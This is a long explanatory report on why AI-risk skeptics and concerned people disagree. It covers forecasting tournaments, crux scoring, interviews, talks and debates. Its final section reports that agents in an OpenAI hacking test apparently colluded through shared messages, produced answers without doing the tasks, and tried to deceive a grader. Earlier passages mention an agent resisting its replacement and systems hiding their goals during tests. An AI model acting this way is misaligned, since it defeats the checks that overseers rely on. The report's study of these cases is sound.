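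Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed the questions in teams made up only of specialists or only of superforecasters, moved into mixed teams, and finally read what other teams had written. They could revise their forecasts at each stage. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. The outcomes of long-range questions, such as those about 2100, won't be known in time to award prizes, so for these the organisers also scored participants on how well they predicted each other's answers. This rewards participants for understanding each other, but those who predict others' answers perfectly can still be wrong about extinction.

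*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. Specialists gave higher estimates than superforecasters for every extinction risk, but the difference was largest for AI. Neither group changed the other's views much.

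Some readers blamed the format. Alexander suggested that many participants had never encountered the arguments about AI, and that a couple of months was too short when they had a dozen other questions to discuss. One participant, Peter McCluskey, noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise, although the organisers say the specialists included well-published AI researchers from leading laboratories.

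### How the near-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's near-term questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and specialists had been about equally accurate overall. Both groups predicted too late a date for when AI would first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The median superforecaster said 2035 and the median specialist 2030, but systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

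This forecasting error matters for anyone who relies on superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk, because those estimates depend partly on AI taking a long time to become dangerous.

But forecasters don't always underestimate AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* discusses predictions that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, would reach about 90%, when it ended the year nearer 80%. Epoch AI doubted that faulty test problems explained the shortfall, but an OpenAI audit in February 2026 found more faulty problems than Epoch AI had assumed.

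Since neither group won overall, the scores give no reason to prefer one group's estimate for 2100. Even a clear win would only have shown skill at forecasting about three years ahead.

### Eight weeks of argument in 2023

The institute ran its second project, designed partly to answer complaints about the first, in April and May 2023. It recruited 11 skeptics (nine superforecasters and two specialists) and 11 concerned people. The skeptics had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their reasoning well. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to put the chance above 10%.

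The skeptics began by reading *The Most Important Century*, a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, and other material on existential risk. Most of them also attended three question sessions with experts on AI risk. The two groups argued with each other on a private forum, where moderators stepped in when the tone became combative. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, where they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. The organisers paid participants by the hour. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

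The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organisers defined this as human extinction, or a collapse that keeps either the population below a million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. An AI that took permanent control but kept billions of people alive would not count, although many people who fear existential risk have that outcome in mind. One concerned participant lowered their estimate because they moved some of the probability from catastrophe to this kind of takeover.

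| Estimated chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Skeptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The gap hardly closed, and the arguments may explain little of the change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were responding to AI in the months after GPT-4 came out. Only one cited something that sounds like a point from the debate, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arose. Among the skeptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error. No comparison group followed the same news without arguing, so nobody can say how much the project contributed.

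Rosenberg and colleagues tested four possible explanations for the lasting disagreement: the two sides misunderstood each other, they expected different things by 2030, they expected different things in the longer run, or they disagreed about how to reason about the future.

### Whether the two sides understood each other

At the end, the organisers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side, and the two groups gave largely the same lists. Concerned participants could explain the skeptics' arguments that extinction requires many unprecedented things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for concern is mostly theoretical. Skeptics could explain the other group's worries about rapid progress, the difficulty of giving AI the right goals, and the commercial pressure on companies to be careless.

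However, the concerned group's own list began with the claim that human survival requires many things to go right. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project noticed that the skeptics' version left this out. The omission is important because a skeptic who multiplies the probabilities of the steps to disaster gets a small chance of extinction, while a concerned person who does the same for the steps to safety gets a small chance of survival. Each then expects the other to provide the extraordinary evidence.

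Most participants said they were satisfied with the other group, but three of the 11 concerned participants were dissatisfied, and some people thought the other side still misunderstood them. A person can list an argument correctly without seeing why anyone finds it convincing. Still, the simplest version of the unfamiliarity explanation, that skeptics have not heard the arguments, fits these skeptics badly, because after they had spent a median of 80 hours on the subject, their median estimate had risen by only 0.02 percentage points.

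### Finding and scoring cruxes

To test whether different expectations for 2030 explained the gap, the organisers and participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The organisers turned 33 of them into forecasting questions that took about ten minutes each, and developed four questions meant to take about an hour each. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. The organisers then calculated each person's implied probability of catastrophe if the event did not happen.

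They scored the cruxes in two ways. The first, "value of information," measures how much a person expects the answer to a question to change her own estimate. A question scores well only if she is unsure of the answer and the answer would substantially change her estimate. In the report's example, Alice gives existential catastrophe a 20% chance. She thinks there is a 35% chance of evidence by 2030 that AI copies itself and avoids shutdown. That evidence would raise her estimate to 28%, and its absence would lower it to 15.7%.

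Rosenberg and colleagues measure these changes on a logarithmic scale, because they think a move from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. If *p* is Alice's estimate now and *q* her estimate once she knows the answer, the size of the change is *q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)). The value of information is the average of this size over the two possible answers, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. The best possible question would reveal whether the catastrophe happens. Alice's question is worth about 2% of that, which is about as good as the concerned group's best questions were for its median member.

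"Value of discrimination" measures how much the answer to a question should change the disagreement between two people. It is positive if they should end up closer together and negative if further apart. The two people usually disagree about how likely the event is, so the organisers combine their probabilities by taking the geometric mean of their odds.

The best crux overall was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. It was the most promising question for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned person, counting both the quick and the longer version. The pair with the median score, under the aliases Blake and Yael, gave this outcome a 15% and a 31.5% chance respectively, which combine to about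 22%.

| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If testers find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that the answer would close 5.35% of this gap on average, from 22.7 points to 21.48. The percentage comes from their logarithmic measure of disagreement. Averaging the gaps in the table instead gives 21.7 points, a reduction of about 4.6%. By either measure, around 95% of the disagreement would remain.

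This crux would bring the two groups closer mainly if 2030 passed without a positive finding. The median skeptic gave such a finding only a 1% chance, though it would raise her risk estimate from 0.1% to 1%. The median concerned participant gave it a 25% chance, and its absence would lower her risk estimate from 25% to about 23%.

Its wording also left a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post on the forum LessWrong unsure how much an AI would have to do. On one reading, the AI would have to break into secure computing clusters, which would take a team of human engineers and is much harder than the other requirements. One skeptic pointed out that a model might pass "only barely". Some concerned participants said a positive finding would reassure them, because it would mean testers were catching dangerous systems. People could therefore argue for years about whether an incident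 like the Hugging Face break-in should count and what it would mean if it did.

Several favourite topics were useless as cruxes. Faster economic growth in the United States, AI-written apps at the top of Apple's charts, compulsory testing of AI systems and a partisan split over AI would not have changed either group's median estimate. These topics may still matter, but people who want to understand their disagreement about extinction would probably learn more by discussing others.

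### A worked crux

The low scores partly follow from logic, because a person's present estimate has to equal the average of the estimates she expects to hold later. If a skeptic who puts the chance of extinction at 0.1% thought there was a 20% chance she would soon raise her estimate to 1%, her estimate today should already be at least 0.2%.

In this illustrative example, both people agree that a certain event would be a bad sign, but they disagree about how likely it is.

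| | Skeptic | Concerned person | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the event | 20% | 60% | |
| Estimate of extinction now | 0.1% | 20% | 19.9 |
| Estimate if the event happens | 0.4% | 25% | 24.6 |
| Estimate if it does not | 0.025% | 12.5% | 12.475 |

The skeptic's and the concerned person's numbers are each internally consistent. For the skeptic, 20% of 0.4% plus 80% of 0.025% is 0.1%. For the concerned person, 60% of 25% plus 40% of 12.5% is 20%.

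The skeptic thinks the event will probably not happen, so she expects the gap to shrink from 19.9 points to 14.9 on average (20% of 24.6 plus 80% of 12.475). The concerned person expects it to shrink only to 19.75. Neither expects her own estimate to change on average. The skeptic expects the concerned person's estimate to fall from 20% to 15%, and the concerned person expects the skeptic's to rise from 0.1% to 0.25%. Both may think they have found a good crux, because each expects the other's estimate to move toward her own.

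Combining their probabilities using the institute's method gives the event a 38% chance and an expected gap of 17.1 points. This is a 14% reduction, much larger than the median pair could expect from the METR question.

The example also shows that people can converge by one measure and diverge by another. The concerned person's estimate is now 200 times the skeptic's. If the event happens, the gap in percentage points widens but the ratio falls to about 63. If it doesn't, the gap narrows but the ratio rises to 500. Percentage points are more useful for comparing expected deaths, while ratios better show how far the skeptic has moved. They should choose a measure before they learn whether the event happens, or each may pick the one that suits her.

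### Longer horizons and broader harms

The groups disagreed less when the organisers asked about longer periods and more kinds of harm. At a participant's suggestion, the organisers asked everyone about three bad outcomes from AI: extinction, the loss of half the human population, and average life satisfaction below 4 out of 10. These are the median probabilities that at least one of these outcomes happens in each period.

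| Period | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

(The periods do not add up to the totals because the figures are medians.)

80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) concludes from this that even some skeptics see a real chance of catastrophe within 1,000 years. The finding shows what these skeptics think, but it is weak evidence about the year 3000 because most research on forecasting skill covers predictions up to two years ahead. The two groups also still disagree about this century under a broader definition of harm. The median concerned participant gave a 32% chance that AI kills more than 60% of humanity before 2100, and the median skeptic gave 1%.

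The groups also largely agreed on step 1 of the argument for existential risk. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI will outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. They differed over what follows, including when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant said 2045, the median skeptic said 2450, and three skeptics said never.

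Skeptics gave several reasons for expecting such a long delay. Important tasks may still need people after AI can do most of the work, as happened with self-driving cars, and machines may take much longer to master physical work than mental work. Societies may also decide not to use the AI they build. The median skeptic gave a 20% chance that powerful AI will exist by 2100 but not be widely deployed, and the median concerned participant gave 4%. A skeptic and a concerned person could productively discuss questions such as which tasks would still need humans and who would decide to hold a powerful system back.

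Many skeptics were also more concerned than one would expect from their probability estimates. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity dies.

### Whom each side would believe

Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the remaining disagreement to the two sides' different priors and to how far each trusts long theoretical arguments. By crux score, the most informative question for each side was about the forecasts of people it trusted. For skeptics, it was whether the median superforecaster from the tournament would put extinction from AI at 5% or more by 2030. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates.

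The alignment researchers' views would not have changed the median skeptic's estimate at all. One skeptic explained that these researchers think so differently from him that a change in their views might give him no reason to change his. Learning the answer to the question would therefore tend to widen the gap, by about 10% for the median pair. Similarly, if experts chosen by the concerned group agreed that someone had solved the alignment problem in theory, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall to 2%, but the median skeptic's would stay the same.

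Participants probably assumed that if someone whose reasoning they trust had changed her mind, she must have seen good evidence. The organisers doubt that they would simply copy their peers. A superforecaster who becomes worried about AI, or an alignment researcher who becomes less worried, might therefore persuade people on her own side whom an opponent could not.

One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary questioned whether the two groups really have different worldviews. If concerned people trust long theoretical arguments only when the subject is AI, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to. Another commenter suggested that they need such arguments here because anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen. To settle this, the same people would need to debate an unrelated question, and the institute has said it would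 like to know whether the difference persists in other debates.

### Who took part and who paid

Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety, paid for the project. Its staff also recommended concerned participants and suggested reading for the skeptics, and it supplied experts for one of the question sessions. A critic could reasonably distrust the exercise because one side's funder had so many roles in it. However, the result did not show the case for concern to be as persuasive as such a funder might have hoped.

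The skeptics also received extra reading and expert sessions on the case for concern, while the concerned group had no matching programme of skeptical material and spent fewer than half as many hours. The project was therefore a better test of whether skeptics could be persuaded than of whether concerned people could.

The organisers chose people for their strong disagreement, good reasoning and willingness to cooperate. This suits a study of disagreement, but the 20% and 0.12% figures do not represent the views of AI safety researchers or forecasters in general. The study also left out many kinds of rejection. No participant represented AI ethicists or accelerationists, and the scoring could not record disagreements about values.

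### What critics make of the result

One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary considers the outcome bad news for the concerned. He reasons that if an argument doesn't persuade smart people with excellent forecasting records, it isn't good enough to overcome the usual rule that long, complicated arguments about the future are wrong. He adds that concerned people have a motive to believe they are doing some of the most important work in history, whereas superforecasters would lose little by raising their estimates to 2% or 3%. He would have read the result differently if the skeptics had all raised their estimates to 1% or 2%.

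This is a fair challenge, and "they need to read more" is a poor answer to it. But the superforecasters earned their records mostly on short-range questions, and the tournament's specialists forecast the mathematics medal more accurately than they did. Several participants who were concerned about AI risk also had strong forecasting records.

The other reading is that neither side had much reason to change its mind. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that the participants got little new evidence from reading each other's comments. In most adversarial collaborations, the opponents run a study together and then have to interpret the same data. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) asked 29 scholars from 13 such projects, mostly in psychology and economics, how the projects had gone. About 34% said that beliefs had changed, 24% said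 they had not, and the rest said it was complicated. None reported that the results favoured their opponent's theory over their own.

These figures may make the method look better than it is, because everyone who replied came from a project that had finished or nearly finished. Tetlock is also an author of the AI study. But 27 of the 29 scholars were willing to do it again, and most described little or no personal conflict. If 34% counts as a normal result when there is new data, small changes after eight weeks of discussion are not very surprising.

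Another criticism is that single probabilities are the wrong tool. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes a six-sided die that has a star on one side and might have stars on three others. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six and could be as high as four in six. CSET prefers methods that report both figures, because people's uncertainty about AI comes mainly from ignorance. A skeptic might then say that the evidence supports a risk of 0.1% but that she cannot rule out 10%, which could tell a concerned person more than either number alone.

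### Running a structured disagreement

The 22 participants in the 2023 project spent roughly 1,200 hours on it in total, estimated from the median hours per person. A laboratory, a church group or a safety organisation could try a smaller version with two people from each side over a few evenings.

1. Agree on the question. Ask separately about extinction, permanent loss of control and smaller catastrophes, and ask about several dates. Otherwise people may argue for weeks about different events.
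2. Choose participants who are curious about the other view. Let each side nominate its own members, include someone with a middling view, and tell everyone who is paying.
3. Appoint a moderator whom both sides trust, and put the rules in writing, including who will analyse and publish the results. Arbiters told Isch and colleagues that they sometimes had to pause heated meetings or negotiate with each side by separate emails.
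4. Collect private estimates and reasons before any discussion. Allow people to give a range.
5. Have each side set the other an equal amount of reading. Each person should then restate the opposing case until someone who holds it accepts the summary.
6. Look for cruxes in pairs. For each one, write down how likely the event is and what each person's estimate would be if it did or did not happen. Check that the averages match the present estimates, and drop questions that would move nobody.
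7. Keep a separate list of unlikely alarms. The median skeptic gave only about a 0.2% chance that AI would kill large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030, so the question scored badly as a crux. But it would have raised her estimate from 0.1% to 1.3%, and it is worth agreeing on such a signal before anything happens.
8. Test the wording on imaginary cases. If participants disagree about whether a case counts, rewrite the question, and choose a judge who does not belong to either side.
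9. Collect the estimates again and ask what caused any change. If possible, also ask similar people who took no part, to separate the effect of the discussion from that of the news.
10. Publish the forecasts, as the institute did with the data and code in the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, and set a date to meet again when the first crux has an answer.

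## Conversations, talks and public debates

Few people will spend 80 hours arguing about AI, as the median skeptic did in the 2023 project. Most will meet the other side in a private conversation, at a talk or in the audience of a debate. A private conversation lets each person answer the other's actual objections, but it reaches only one person at a time. A speaker can reach hundreds of people in an hour but has to guess what they think. A staged debate lets an audience hear each side from people who believe it, but the debaters are trying to win, so they have little reason to concede a good point.

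### Ninety-seven private interviews

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of AI and the risks from advanced systems. Gates selected 92 of them at random from researchers who had submitted papers to two leading machine-learning conferences, according to *Interviews*, the project's page. The other five came from recommendations.

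The recruiting email asked recipients what they thought the largest benefits and risks of AI were, and what attitudes they would want their colleagues to have. Gates later explained that the email did not mention AI safety, and that few people replied, which biased the sample towards friendly people. An email about extinction would probably have attracted people with strong opinions about it. The interviews were also a form of outreach. *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, which introduces the first 11 interviews, describes paid video calls of 40 to 60 minutes in which Gates laid out reasons to worry about long-term risks. A skeptic who expected only a survey might resent that, so anyone who copies the method should tell participants at the start what the interviewer believes.

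Gates asked when advanced AI would arrive and then presented two arguments. One was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous (step 2). The other was that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off or limited, and that this is dangerous too (step 3). Participants were split on both, according to *Draft quantitative analysis of interviews* (Shermohammed and Gates, 2023). These were common objections:

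- Researchers will solve the problem in the normal course of developing AI.
- Humans have bad goals too, so the danger is no worse than the danger from people.
- Companies will test systems and fix the faults before releasing them.
- Designers will not give an AI a goal that causes such trouble.
- AI can be safe enough without doing exactly what people want.
- People, or other AI systems, will supervise it.

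The last objection on this list was about shutdown, and the others were mostly about designers' intentions. The arguments on both topics concluded that the behaviour is dangerous, so a researcher who expected AI to miss its designers' intentions slightly, but saw no great harm in that, had to reject the whole argument. It would be better to ask separately whether AI will behave this way and whether that behaviour would be dangerous.

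Someone worried about AI risk can answer the comparison with humans by pointing out that no human can make a million copies of himself or work without sleep. A skeptic can reply that societies already restrain armies and corporations, which are also more powerful than any one person. The two would then be discussing whether the same restraints would work on AI, a more specific question than the one they started with.

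Other participants accepted much of the argument but ranked the risk below others. Seventeen were more worried about people misusing AI, and 11 thought other large-scale risks were more dangerous. Shermohammed and Gates add that many researchers assume somebody else, such as governments or the leading AI companies, is dealing with the problem.

The interviews took place before ChatGPT came out, and some of the answers are dated. Of the participants who expected advanced AI eventually, only 32% thought it would arrive within 50 years. Of all participants, 22% thought it would never arrive, most often because they could not see how current progress would lead there. That objection is probably less common now.

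Five to six months later, 51% of participants reported that the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. This is a good result for an hour's conversation. The follow-up had a 95% response rate. Both the interviews and the follow-up took place before ChatGPT's release, so the release cannot explain the result. But people are unreliable judges of what changed their beliefs, and a "lasting effect" could mean less concern about AI risk as well as more, since a researcher who became more confident that testing would catch dangerous systems could truthfully report one.

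In the transcripts, 30 people said at some point that advanced AI would never happen, and nine of them also gave a date for it. Shermohammed and Gates looked at four of the nine and found that they gave the date after saying "never", which suggests that they had changed their minds. The change was often small, since four of the nine thought advanced AI would take more than 200 years.

Private exchanges can also make people less worried. Hanania writes that an email discussion with Pinker and an interview with the economist Robin Hanson, both skeptics, shifted his views quite a bit. He already knew both men, which may have made it easier to listen.

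### What machine-learning researchers liked to read

In December 2022, Gates and Collin Burns published *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, a pilot study of introductions to AI safety. About 28 researchers, chosen at random from the authors at three machine-learning conferences, read or watched eight pieces. They rated each piece from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

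The participants' favourite was "More is Different for AI", a series of blog posts by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt. A talk by Carlsmith on power-seeking AI ranked last, just below an essay by Ajeya Cotra on why alignment could be hard. Gates and Burns thought both were excellent and knew that effective altruists liked them. The participants complained about philosophical approaches, speculation and a focus on existential risk or fear. They wanted to hear from AI researchers and see empirical evidence.

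*What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* gives only weak evidence that the same argument will be better received in technical language, because the pieces differed in what they argued as well as in style. In the comments on the study, several readers pointed out that Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment and make no explicit claim about existential risk. Participants may have liked them because there was little to object to. The study also didn't ask whether any of the pieces had changed anyone's mind, so a high rating doesn't show that a researcher was persuaded.

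The authors' reputations may also have mattered, because participants could see who wrote each piece. But Gates, who is not an AI researcher, gave a talk about the interviews that ranked near the top. (The participants were also waiting for Gates to pay them, although Gates found them quite willing to criticise.) The difference between the average liking scores for Steinhardt (5.7) and Gates (5.4) was small enough to be chance.

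One commenter was alarmed by choosing arguments for how convincing they are, since that method works just as well for false claims. Another replied that he would be happy for skeptics to use it on him, by starting with points that made sense to him and giving him time to think. A speaker can meet both concerns by using only arguments she believes are sound, picking the one that answers the listener's objection, and saying openly where it leads.

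### A talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Soares spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments he had collected from colleagues and others. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Kestin and Soares report the effect in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Of about 180 attendees, 129 answered a survey before the event and 113 afterwards. The study matched both sets of answers for 89 people, about half the audience.

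The median estimate of the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%, which overstates the change. People chose from seven ranges, and the study used the midpoint of each, so 50% stands for "40–60%" and 70% for "60–80%". The median can jump a whole range when only a few people near the middle change their answers. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people chose a higher range after the event, six chose a lower one and 54 chose the same one.

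People who already knew the subject moved less.

| Familiarity before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(The table leaves out the one person who had heard nothing at all.)

Familiarity and the change were moderately correlated (−0.38). All the groups began with similar estimates, so the correlation did not arise because familiar people were already more worried, as they were in Field's survey. The two experts who lowered their estimates are too few to support any conclusion. Kestin and Soares also asked about familiarity only after the event, when people who had just heard several surprising arguments might have decided that they had known very little before.

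Newcomers may have moved most because they learned the most, or because they are easily swayed by whoever is speaking. The study had no control group, so it cannot separate these explanations. If LeCun had spoken to a similar audience for an hour, newcomers might have moved just as far in the other direction. Kestin and Soares calculate that their data are 3,734 times more likely if people tended to move up than if they were equally likely to move either way. This makes chance an unlikely explanation, but people may have moved up out of politeness to a speaker who had just spent an hour warning them. Kestin and Soares also report no later survey, so it is unclear whether the change lasted.

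Forty people answered only the first survey. If none of them changed their estimates, the share of people who raised theirs falls from 33% to 22%.

For anyone interested in bridging the gap, the event's biggest limitation is that most of the audience was already sympathetic. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the 89 people agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and only about six did not. The event therefore provides some evidence that a talk can increase concern among sympathetic people, but almost none about its effect on skeptics.

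### The Munk Debate

At a Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023, Bengio and Tegmark defended the motion that "AI research and development poses an existential threat." LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (not Margaret Mitchell of the Stochastic Parrots paper) opposed it. The audience at a Munk Debate votes before and after the arguments, and the side that gains the most support between the votes wins. About two thirds of the Toronto audience accepted the motion in the first vote.

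*Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, an account by a supporter of their side, reports that the first vote was 67% to 33% for the motion and 92% of the audience said they could change their minds. The voting system failed at the end, so the organisers collected the second vote by email. According to Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), the skeptics won by a swing of three points, which implies that about 64% still accepted the motion.

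A swing this small could appear even if nobody changed their mind. If 40% of the people who accepted the motion answered the email, and 46% of those who rejected it, the motion's share of the votes would fall from 67% to 64%. The organisers also had trouble with their count in 2018, when they announced that the populist Steve Bannon had won over the audience, then corrected the result to no net change.

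The swing also doesn't show how many people changed sides. Munk Debates (2023) reported that only 3% of the audience changed their opinion, but three points is the net change. It could mean that 3% moved to the skeptics' side and nobody moved away, or that 20% moved to it and 17% moved away, in which case 37% of the audience changed sides. The organisers could find out by linking each person's two votes, as Kestin and Soares did.

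The vote does not establish whether the debate informed people or hardened their views. Other Munk Debates have moved their audiences by as much as 28 points, so the format can persuade. But it is hard to know what the Toronto audience was voting on, because one commenter said the debaters did not explain what an existential risk is until partway through. The two skeptics also disagreed with each other, which a single vote could not show. LeCun expected engineers to keep superhuman AI under control, while Mitchell thought fears of it were ungrounded speculation. People persuaded by LeCun would need a very different conversation afterwards from those persuaded by Mitchell.

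The supporter's account gives some reason to worry that debates harden people's views. He had not expected to change his mind, and he left thinking that LeCun and Mitchell had far weaker arguments. He drew lessons about how his side could argue better next time. But he also thought more highly of LeCun afterwards, because he believed LeCun recognised how powerful AI could become. One commenter who favoured the skeptics moved towards Bengio because the skeptics had only made points he already knew. These two people cared enough to write about the debate, and the rest of the audience may have reacted differently.

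In 2015 Pinker and the writer Matt Ridley beat their opponents by two points in a Munk Debate on whether humanity's best days lie ahead. When Alexander challenged him to a debate in 2026, many podcasters and debating societies offered to host it before Pinker had answered. Such hosts gain an audience from a clash whether or not anyone learns from it. Pinker declined, and the two men exchanged letters instead, which let each look up what the other had said and take weeks to reply.

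A staged debate can still show an audience that informed people disagree. The debaters could meet privately beforehand to agree on definitions, and each could begin by stating the other's case.

### A procedure for conversation

Suppose a safety researcher is having lunch with an engineer who builds hospital software and thinks fear of extinction from AI is silly.

1. **Ask before arguing.** The researcher asks what the engineer expects from AI and what worries her about it. She says that companies will test their systems, so she isn't worried. The researcher has an answer ready about systems that hide their goals during tests, but doesn't give it yet.
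2. **Restate her view until she accepts the summary.** The researcher says, "You think testing would catch a dangerous system before release." The engineer says no. She expects some dangerous systems to get through, as faulty medical software does, but thinks people will notice the damage and repair it. She is therefore rejecting step 5, that the result would be permanent, and the answer about hidden goals would have been wasted.
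3. **Look for the crux.** They agree that the important question is whether the first serious failure could be too large to recover from. The engineer says she would worry much more if an AI could keep running on computers that nobody could find or switch off.
4. **Say what would change your own mind.** The researcher says that he would halve his estimate if companies went five years without losing control of an agent, even briefly, while their systems became much more capable. The engineer can now check whether he means it.

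The evidence for these steps is uneven.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Ask before arguing | Practitioners' advice. Gates's interviews mixed questions with arguments, so they cannot show which of the two had the lasting effect. |
| Restate the other view | Some evidence. Participants in the 2023 project summarised each other's views in pairs, and by the end each side could list most of the other's main arguments. Nobody tested a similar group that skipped this step. |
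| Look for the crux | Some evidence that it shows where people disagree, and little that it brings them together. The best crux in the 2023 project would have closed only about 5% of the gap between the median pair. |
| Say what would change your own mind | Practitioners' advice. |

Restating someone's position accurately is harder than it looks, even for an ally. The supporter's account of the Munk Debate originally said that Bengio put the probability of existential risk between 10% and 50%. A commenter writing as Bengio corrected it, explaining that the figure was for superhuman AI and came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop.

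The final step works only if the answer is specific. Nearly everyone asked in Toronto said they could change their minds, but that was easy to say and didn't commit them to anything.

Based on the interviews, Shermohammed and Gates also recommend distinguishing the danger of AI itself from the danger of bad people using it, and sending someone with a strong technical background to talk to researchers who doubt that advanced AI is possible. They found that researchers who might work on alignment wanted specific technical problems that suited their skills. Changing a researcher's mind may therefore not lead to alignment work if there is no such problem to offer them.

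### Signs of failure

People often express agreement to be kind or to end a conversation. Gates asked 55 participants whether they would be interested in working on alignment, and 13 said they might be, but almost all of them said they would first need to learn more, or would need a more specific question or some incentive. An organiser who counted them as recruits would have mistaken politeness, or at best curiosity, for agreement. The gap between the 51% who reported a lasting effect on their beliefs and the 15% who did something new at work is another reason not to take expressed agreement at face value.

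One way to check whether someone was persuaded or just being polite is to ask her, a few weeks later, to explain what she now thinks and what she still finds wrong with the argument. Someone other than the speaker should ask, and the answers should be anonymous. If she used to reject the argument and now can't name any objection to it, she was probably being polite.

Organisers can also overestimate their success by counting only the people who came, stayed or seemed receptive. Gates asked 58 participants whether they had changed their minds about anything during the interview, and 24 (41%) said yes. But Gates added the question partway through the project and tended not to ask people who seemed unmoved or frustrated. If none of the other 39 participants had changed their minds, the share across all 97 would be 25%.

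Counting only the people who attend a talk can overstate its effect. Suppose a safety group invites 200 employees of an AI company to a talk. If 40 come and 20 leave more worried, the group could report that it moved half its audience, but that is only a tenth of the people it invited. The other 160 may include nearly all the skeptics it wanted to reach, and some may have stayed away because of the title. The group should record how many people it invited and ask a few of those who didn't come what they would have come to hear.

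## Demonstrations and real incidents as evidence

People unmoved by arguments about future AI may take notice when an existing system does something dangerous. Many skeptics in the 2023 project said they would. A demonstration at least gives people something to examine, and Khlaaf says in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that people must be able to prove or disprove a scientific claim.

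A bad demonstration can be worse than none. Suppose a company tells an agent to protect its goal at any cost, shows it a memo about its replacement, and then announces that it tried to block the replacement. A skeptic will answer that the agent took the hint, and she will trust the next announcement less. A demonstration is harder to dismiss if it has these features:

1. The agent is doing something like its ordinary work, in a setting where it could do real damage.
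2. Nobody has steered it towards the result through its instructions or training.
3. Researchers outside the company get the same result.
4. Someone predicted the result beforehand and said what a different result would mean.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each told to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, and their instructions said that any other method would count as a failure. The test's designers estimate that, by mistake, 30% to 40% of the target programs were impossible to break into this way.

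*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the main independent account of what followed. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They spent six days at OpenAI, unpaid, and analysed the records of about 1,300 agents.

On 8 July an agent with an impossible task found a way to leave messages for other agents. About 1,200 agents joined in and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the tasks. But they believed an automated marker would read their records and fail them for cheating, so they looked for ways to deceive it. OpenAI had not set up any such check, and the agents could have got full marks by handing in the answers.

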